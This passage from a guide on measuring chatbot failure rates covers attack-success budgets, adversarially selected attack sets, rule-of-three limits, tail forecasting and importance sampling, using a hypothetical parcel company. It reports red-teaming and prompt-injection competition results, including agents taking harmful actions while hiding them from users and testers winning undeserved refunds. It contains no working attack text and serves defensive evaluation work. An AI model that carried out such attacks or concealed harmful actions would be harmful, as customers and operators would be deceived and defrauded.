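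The forecast assumes that every target will fail eventually. If half the targets can never fail, the share that fails can't exceed 50%, however many tries the attacker makes. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports a case in which the method did not work. Many targets never failed in 100 tries, while others failed nearly every time. Even a version of the model that allowed for immune targets did not fit the results, so the paper makes no forecast beyond 100 tries. An evaluator who wants to know what happens at 1,000 tries should make 1,000 tries against at least some of the targets.

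### Reporting success against a budget

For automated attacks that don't learn from earlier tries, the evaluator can make *n* tries against a target and estimate success for any smaller budget *k*. If *c* of the tries succeed:

estimated success within *k* tries = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* of the recorded tries, picked at random, are all failures. With two successes in ten tries, the estimate for three tries is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The evaluator then averages the estimates for all the targets.

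Pooling all tries across targets gives too much weight to the targets that were attacked most often. If attackers succeed in 9 of 900 tries against one target and 50 of 100 against another, the pooled success rate is 5.9%, but the average of the two targets' success rates is 25.5%.

Human attackers learn from each failure, so their tries are not independent. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, counts an attack that adapts over several steps as one trial with its own budget. The parcel company can do the same with its hired testers, who obtained an undeserved refund in 61 of 500 trials. It can report when those successes came:

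| Attempts allowed | Trials that succeeded | Share of 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 27 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 44 | 8.8% |
| 20 | 61 | 12.2% |

The figures were still rising at 20 attempts, so readers shouldn't treat 12.2% as a ceiling. The company should also make a similar table for time spent, because a person who plans for an hour before each attempt is a different threat from one who types 20 quick variations.

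The spread of success among the testers matters too. If 25 testers did 20 trials each and three of them produced 40 of the 61 successes, those three succeeded in 67% of their trials and the other 22 in about 5%. The average of 12.2% describes neither group. Treating the 500 trials as independent would give a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, but allowing for the differences between testers raises it to about 4 points. Reducing it much would require more testers, not more trials from the same people.

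A tester may give up after six attempts, before reaching the limit. Excluding such trials could inflate the testers' success rate if people quit when the chatbot seems hard to beat. The company can count these trials as failures if it reports how many there were.

Readers also need to know which safeguards were on and where the system was running. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

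Not all developers publish such figures. In a mid-2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for several budgets, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 and Google published no test of this kind of attack for Gemini 3.

### Attacks chosen because they beat one model

Once testers have found attacks that work, the company may want to reuse them to compare chatbots. This is unfair to the chatbot on which they found the attacks. If chatbots A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 possible attacks, with 40 in common, they are equally weak. But if testers work only on A and keep the 100 attacks that beat it, A will fail on all of them and B on only 40.

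Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models and four sets of ordinary comprehension and reasoning questions. For each model, they removed the questions it answered easily and tested all 18 models on the rest. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when its own easy questions were removed, and none rose.

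Selection also made the rankings unstable. On one set of questions, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after selection with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. The scores were so close together that a few answers could change the order. Human labellers had also agreed less on the remaining questions, so some of the difficulty may have come from ambiguous questions or wrong labels.

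The models above were older and the questions harmless, but attacks on agents raise the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the weakest model in the competition, yet two others did worse against the collected attacks. Of these attacks, 44 had originally succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the collection consisted mainly of attacks that had beaten weaker models.

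Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A collection drawn only from attacks that beat weak models could therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable.

The team also tried the attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison favours Gemini 3 Pro because none of the attacks had been selected for beating it, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if all 344 attacks that originally beat Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on it again, excluding them would lower the success rate against it only to about 37%.

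If the company uses existing attacks to compare A and B, it should choose attacks that people found on other chatbots, including strong ones, to make the comparison fair. Phang and colleagues suggest combining several source models and not judging a set's difficulty by how those models perform on it. The company should also withhold all the attacks by some testers from the developers, to check whether a defence works against people whose methods the developers have not seen.

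Fresh attacks are even better if the company can afford them. It can assign new testers to A or B at random, hide which is which, and give everyone the same budget. The organisers of both agent competitions plan to keep adding new attacks, and the 2025 organisers also intended to keep their leaderboard private, which makes it harder for developers to prepare for particular attacks.

### Whether stress tests exaggerate the risk

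Stress tests can make systems look more dangerous than they are in use. People found fault with 45% of the replies from Xu and colleagues' original chatbot in conversations designed to provoke it, while a classifier flagged only 1.8% of its replies in friendly conversations. The measures differ, and the raters thought that most people would object to only 12% of the replies to provocation, but that is still far more than 1.8%. Sets of difficult prompts also did poorly when OpenAI used them to forecast failure rates in ordinary use.

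Competition rules can make attacks easier than in practice. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the whole conversation before the attack and told them exactly which action to aim for. They therefore call their success rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks.

That conclusion is too strong, because the rates average over beginners and failed experiments, and a skilled attacker could do much better. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it, so an agent that took the harmful action and then mentioned the suspicious instruction would have counted as having resisted. A successful attack would also have gone uncounted if the participant never asked for a verdict.

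The reply to the critics is that a few attackers can cause most of the harm. Suppose the parcel company's chatbot mishandles 3,900 hostile conversations a month at an average cost of $2, or $7,800. A small group of fraudsters then finds a way to get undeserved refunds and uses it 1,000 times at $60 each. Those conversations are 0.1% of the month's million but account for $60,000 of the $67,800 lost, or 88%. A random sample taken the month before would have contained none of them.

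The stress test would not have predicted the $60,000 either, but it could have shown that the attack was possible and how much effort it took.

The company should give the test more weight when it can't limit the damage from an attack. If it caps refunds and a person reviews repeated claims, it can tolerate some successful attacks and track how common they are. But it can't undo disclosing a customer's address to a violent former partner, so one success by a patient tester is reason enough to remove the chatbot's access to addresses, even if the log contains no such attack.

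## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

Suppose the parcel company checks 10,000 random conversations and finds none in which the chatbot gave away another customer's address. This limits how high the rate of such leaks is likely to be, but doesn't prove that it is zero.

### What a clean result proves

If a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent random draws is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

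upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3 / *n*

If 10,000 conversations contain no disclosures, the upper limit on the disclosure rate is 0.03%. At a million conversations a month, the company could still have up to 300 disclosures.

Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it when some were claiming to have had no deaths or complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

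The rule assumes that the reviewers notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of treatments, therefore advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harms. If the company's reviewers catch only half of all disclosures, the limit doubles to 6 / *n*.

The draws also have to be independent. If the company sends 100 messages 100 times each and sees no failure in the 10,000 answers, it has still tried only 100 messages, so as many as 3% of all messages might cause a failure every time.

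Published zeros are often hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines several zero or near-zero results from AI developers. For one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. For another, Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each. A report on Gemini describes tests that allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. None of these counts can simply replace *n* in the formula. When a 0% is published without a count, there may still have been failures, since 4 in 1,000 also rounds to 0%.

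Random sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. To put an upper limit of one in 10 million on the failure rate, the parcel company would need 30 million conversations without a failure, which is two and a half years of traffic.

Kaur calculates how well a clean result, meaning one with no failures, distinguishes a given failure rate from one half as high. With 520 independent prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. Even 100,000 clean tests would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher rate were below about 0.0014%. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends looking for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

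### The smallest rate OpenAI's audit could detect

Before checking how GPT-5.4 had behaved in ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues preregistered a prediction that it would show no new type of misbehaviour above a certain rate. They calculated that threshold from the size of their sample and three assumptions:

- The sample would contain about 700,000 replies.
- The audit would find any new type that appeared at least ten times.
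- There would be no more than ten new types.
- The chance of missing any type above the threshold should be at most 5% in total, or 0.5% for each of the ten.

A type at the threshold must therefore have a 99.5% chance of appearing at least ten times. This requires an average of 20 appearances in 700,000 replies, which is one in 35,000, or about 0.003%.

The audit found no new types of failure, but it could easily have missed rarer ones. A type that occurred once in 100,000 replies would have appeared ten or more times in only about 17% of samples of this size, yet it would occur 10,000 times in a billion replies. The audit might also miss some types that did appear ten times, since the team had tested it only on calculator hacking.

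The threshold applies to each type of failure separately, but many rare types can add up. If 1,000 types each occurred once in 100,000 replies, together they would affect about 1% of replies. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates this total for types not yet seen, which is the chance that the next test will reveal a new one. The classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 types of failure each appeared once in 10,000 conversations, the estimated chance of a new type in the next conversation is about 0.12%.

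Developers often check their results during testing and stop when the results look good. An ordinary 95% limit on the chance that the next test produces a new type is then wrong more than 5% of the time. Li and colleagues provide a limit that stays valid however often developers check their results. The calculation imagines a gambler who bets before each test that no new type will appear, at odds that would not be profitable if the chance of a new type were above the limit. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the chance is below it. On records of real sessions with coding agents, this limit was tighter than the one from the Good–Turing method with a simple correction for repeated checks.

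The limit covers how likely a new type of failure is, but not how serious it would be. A new type could be as minor as an odd greeting or as serious as a leaked address.

### People outside the sampling frame

All these limits apply only to inputs that could have entered the sample. In the parcel company's sampling statement, the frame covers about 88% of conversations. Finding no disclosures in 10,000 conversations from the frame gives it a limit of 0.03%. The other 12% of conversations are like an empty stratum, so the limit for all conversations is about 12%, however large the sample from the frame.

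*Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents respond and none report a burglary, we can be more confident that burglary is rare there than if only 10% respond and none report one. Even 99% coverage would leave the parcel company with 10,000 unseen conversations a month, which is a lot when one disclosure could put someone in danger.

If inputs are merely underrepresented, the company can correct the limit. Suppose only hostile inputs lead to disclosures, and they are a tenth as common in the evaluation set as in real use. The real disclosure rate is then ten times the rate in the set, so the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. Li and colleagues extend their method to cover test inputs that differ from real ones in a known way. Any limit may stop being valid once attackers adapt.

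### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An evaluation can miss a failure because nobody sent the message that causes it, or because the chatbot's answers to that message vary and it happened to give a good one.

Suppose the chatbot gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 ordinary messages. If it receives 900,000 such messages a month, it will give about 90 harmful answers, even though no user was hostile or careless. Another failure might occur every time someone sends a particular strange message, but only one customer a year sends it. The company should send the same messages many times to find the first kind of failure, and a wider variety of messages to find the second.

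In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show that repeating a request many times can reveal failures that a single answer misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words at random in the usual way and answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

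Messages from cooperative users are therefore still useful for finding rare outputs if the company repeats them enough, but they are much less useful for finding rare inputs.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A message can be risky even if it hasn't caused a failure yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest messages in a small test to forecast the riskiest one in a much larger number:

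1. Draw a set of messages, such as 1,000, and estimate the probability *p* that each one produces the failure.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and find the share of messages that score at least as high as each.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of messages expected after release.

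log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

The evaluator takes *a* and *b* from the fitted line, uses the equation to get a score for the riskiest of *n* messages, and converts that score back to a probability. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values.

For example, suppose one message in 100 has a failure probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least one in 100,000. Extending the line through these two points gives a failure probability of about one in 3,000 for the riskiest of 100,000 messages. A test with one answer to each of 1,000 messages would almost certainly show no failures.

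In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual figure 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was about 50-fold, compared with about 250-fold for a simpler method.

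Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out answers that give the same instructions in different words. In a smaller test that used Claude 3.5 Haiku's actual answers, the average error was only about 1.5-fold.

The method assumes that the test messages and later messages come from the same distribution. No person wrote the hostile requests in the main test, and the simulated attackers did not adapt when the model refused. The test also left out careless users. The forecasts therefore apply to further requests from the same generator, not to requests from the public.

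Jones and colleagues suggest using past messages or a small beta test to make the forecast relevant to deployment. A beta test could bring back the bias from cooperative users, because the ten riskiest messages from polite volunteers can only be used to forecast what a larger group of polite volunteers would send. A random sample from the company's log would be better, although it would still miss people who refuse to have their messages analyzed.

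### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one particular message. They use importance sampling, which applies the idea behind two-stage sampling to answers instead of inputs:

1. Change the numbers that the model computes internally so that it becomes more likely to misbehave.
2. Collect answers to the message from this less safe version.
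3. Have another model judge which answers are harmful.
4. Count each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the less safe version.

estimated risk = (1 / *k*) × sum of *h* × (*p*₀ / *p*₁)

Here *k* is the number of answers. For each answer, *h* is 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. The original model produces that exact answer with probability *p*₀, and the less safe model produces it with probability *p*₁.

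Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times as likely under that version as under the original model. Each then counts as 0.001, so the estimated risk for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. If the company had collected 500 answers from the original model instead, it would have found no harmful ones about 95% of the time.

On the 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method works less well if the less safe version fails in different ways from the original. A few answers with very large ratios can then dominate the estimate, or the sample may miss the original model's failures altogether.

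A result for one wording of a request may not apply to others, so the company shouldn't treat one tidy wording as representative of all the ways customers might ask. The researchers had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ordinary ways each, and the risk sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about 5 in a trillion, which is far too small to check by direct sampling, to 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of the 25 versions.

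Importance sampling does not give a deployment rate by itself, because it makes no assumption about which messages people send. To get that rate, the company has to weight each message's risk by its share of real traffic, as it does with strata. Any careless or hostile messages missing from the evaluation set will also be missing from the result. The harmful requests in the experiment came from a benchmark, and Angell and colleagues leave realistic user messages to future work. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which a company that rents a model through an API usually doesn't have.

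### RareTrap

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe RareTrap, which needs only a model's replies. It estimates how often randomly generated prompts cause severe behaviour, such as an extremely long reply that wastes computing power. The method approaches the severe cases in stages:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and measure the severity of each reply.
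2. Choose a threshold that 10% of the replies reach.
3. Make random changes to the prompts that reached it, keeping only changes that still produce a reply above the threshold, until there are 1,000 cases again.
4. Choose a higher threshold in the same way, and repeat until at least 10% of the replies reach the target.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(target | last level)

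The vertical bar means "given", so P(level 2 | level 1) is the share of level 1 cases that also reach level 2. The researchers applied this to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, with a target of 20,000 tokens:

| Length of reply | Share of the previous level | Share of all random prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 878 tokens | 10% | 10% |
| At least 1,719 tokens | 10% | 1% |
| At least 8,118 tokens | 10% | 0.1% |
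| At least 20,000 tokens | 33.5% | 0.0335% |

The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. The run took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of independent random prompts would have produced about one such reply on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and its average estimate fell within direct sampling's 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by these comparisons. The method assumes that a prompt always gets the same reply. They ensured this for the open models but not for Sonnet, so the Sonnet figure is less certain.

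RareTrap builds its prompts from the vocabulary of a second language model, so they are neither attacks by hostile people nor messages from careless ones. Most are unreadable strings of characters from several writing systems. The estimated chance that Qwen3.8-27B would give an extremely repetitive reply was 5.0% with one choice of second model and 0.09% with another.

The researchers describe their probabilities as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". RareTrap could help the parcel company compare how two chatbots handle the same kind of nonsense, but not forecast how many customers will get a 20,000-token reply. To adapt it for forecasting, the company would need a way to alter real messages so that the results are still messages customers might plausibly send.

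### Choosing a method

The parcel company should first decide the highest failure rate it can tolerate and whether its frame includes the people likely to cause the failure. It can then use these rules:

1. **Take a larger random sample** if the frame is adequate and the company can check comfortably more than 3 / (tolerable rate) conversations. The bare minimum is risky, because a chatbot that fails at half the tolerable rate would pass with no failures only 22% of the time.
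2. **Take a weighted sample** if a random one would be too large and the company has good evidence of where nearly all the failures occur.
3. **Use a rare-event method** if the company knows which inputs matter but the failures are too rare for ordinary sampling. Importance sampling suits rare answers to known messages, and forecasting from the largest risks suits a representative set of messages. If the inputs are artificial, the company should report the result only for those inputs.
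4. **State that the rate is unknown** if important users are missing from the frame and nobody can estimate their share of use and failure rate, or if none of the other methods can reach the tolerable rate.

The second rule requires good evidence because a weighted sample with no failures can give a higher limit than a random sample of the same size. Suppose staff label 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged conversations, as in the earlier design, and find no disclosures. The unflagged stratum makes up 95% of the log, so the overall limit is about 0.29%, compared with 0.15% for 2,000 random conversations. If the company could show that disclosures occur only in flagged conversations, the limit would fall to 0.015%.

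For address disclosures, the company might tolerate no more than one in 10 million conversations. It can't check 30 million, doesn't know which messages would cause a disclosure, and has no data on people who refuse analysis. It could report the following:

"We found no address disclosures in 10,000 random conversations with customers who allow analysis. The 95% upper limit on the disclosure rate for these customers is 0.03%, far above the rate we could accept. We do not know the rate for other customers or for people who deliberately try to obtain an address."
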